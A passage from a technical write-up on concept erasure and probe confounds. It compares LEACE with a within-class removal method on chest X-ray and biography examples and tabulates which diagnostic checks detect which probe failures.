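They illustrate this with chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. The lung is collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though classifiers using only the erased activations identified tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would. An experiment in the LEACE paper fits this account. Removing gender from biographies reduced the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

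He and colleagues propose a version that removes the attribute's mean differences within each class of the task label. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. The method requires examples labeled for both the task and the attribute, including some where the two labels conflict. It deliberately leaves any information about the attribute that can be inferred from the task label.

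### Which check can find which failure

In the table, "partly" means a check may give a warning but can miss the failure or confuse it with another. Correlated features have separate columns for confounds researchers have thought of, confounds they haven't, and changes in how features such as suppressors correlate with one another.

| Check | Memorisation | Suspected confound | Unsuspected confound | Changed feature correlations | Direction the model doesn't use |
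|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Control task with random labels | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Labels shuffled within confound groups | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Classifier on surface text | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Worst-group accuracy, spuriousness score | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Regressing out or erasing the confound | yes | partly | no | no | no |
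| Matched test set | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Reversed test set | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Transfer to other datasets | yes | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Frozen compared with refitted probe | no | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Cosine with a confound probe, plain or covariance-weighted | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Plain compared with whitened direction | no | partly | partly | partly | no |
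| Probe fitted to false positives | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Steering | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Projection, amnesic probing | no | no | no | no | partly |

### Three checks on the two-feature example

In the two-feature example with a noisy core feature, the least-squares probe relies mainly on the confound and reaches 95% training accuracy, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only the core feature. The table compares both probes on control tasks and on their cosine similarity to a confound probe fitted to balanced data.

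| | Least squares | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, random labels | 45 points | 34 points |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within confound groups | 0 points | 6 points |
| Cosine with the confound probe | 0.97 | 0 |
| The same, with the confound feature multiplied by 20 | 0.19 | 0 |

The confounded probe ranks higher on the ordinary control task. Shuffling the labels within confound groups reverses the ranking, because a probe fitted to the shuffled labels can still reach 95% accuracy by using the confound. The cosine also clearly indicates the problem at first, but it falls to 0.19 when the confound feature is made 20 times larger, even though the least-squares predictions stay exactly the same. The covariance-weighted cosine on balanced data is 0.94 at both sizes.

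The third check erases the confound from the activations and refits the probe. The next table gives the probe's accuracy when the correlation r between target and confound changes after fitting, with the eraser and probe frozen.

| Method | r = 0.9, as in training | r = 0 | r = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95% | 51% | 6% |
| LEACE | 56% | 75% | 95% |
| Removal within each target class | 84% | 84% | 84% |

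LEACE leaves only one usable score, the core feature minus 0.9 times the confound feature. The refitted target probe therefore depends on the confound with the opposite sign, even though a linear probe can no longer predict the confound in training. This makes the target probe nearly useless in training and very accurate when the correlation reverses. Removal within each target class deletes the confound feature and leaves the core feature intact, but this works only because 5% of the training examples are conflicting.
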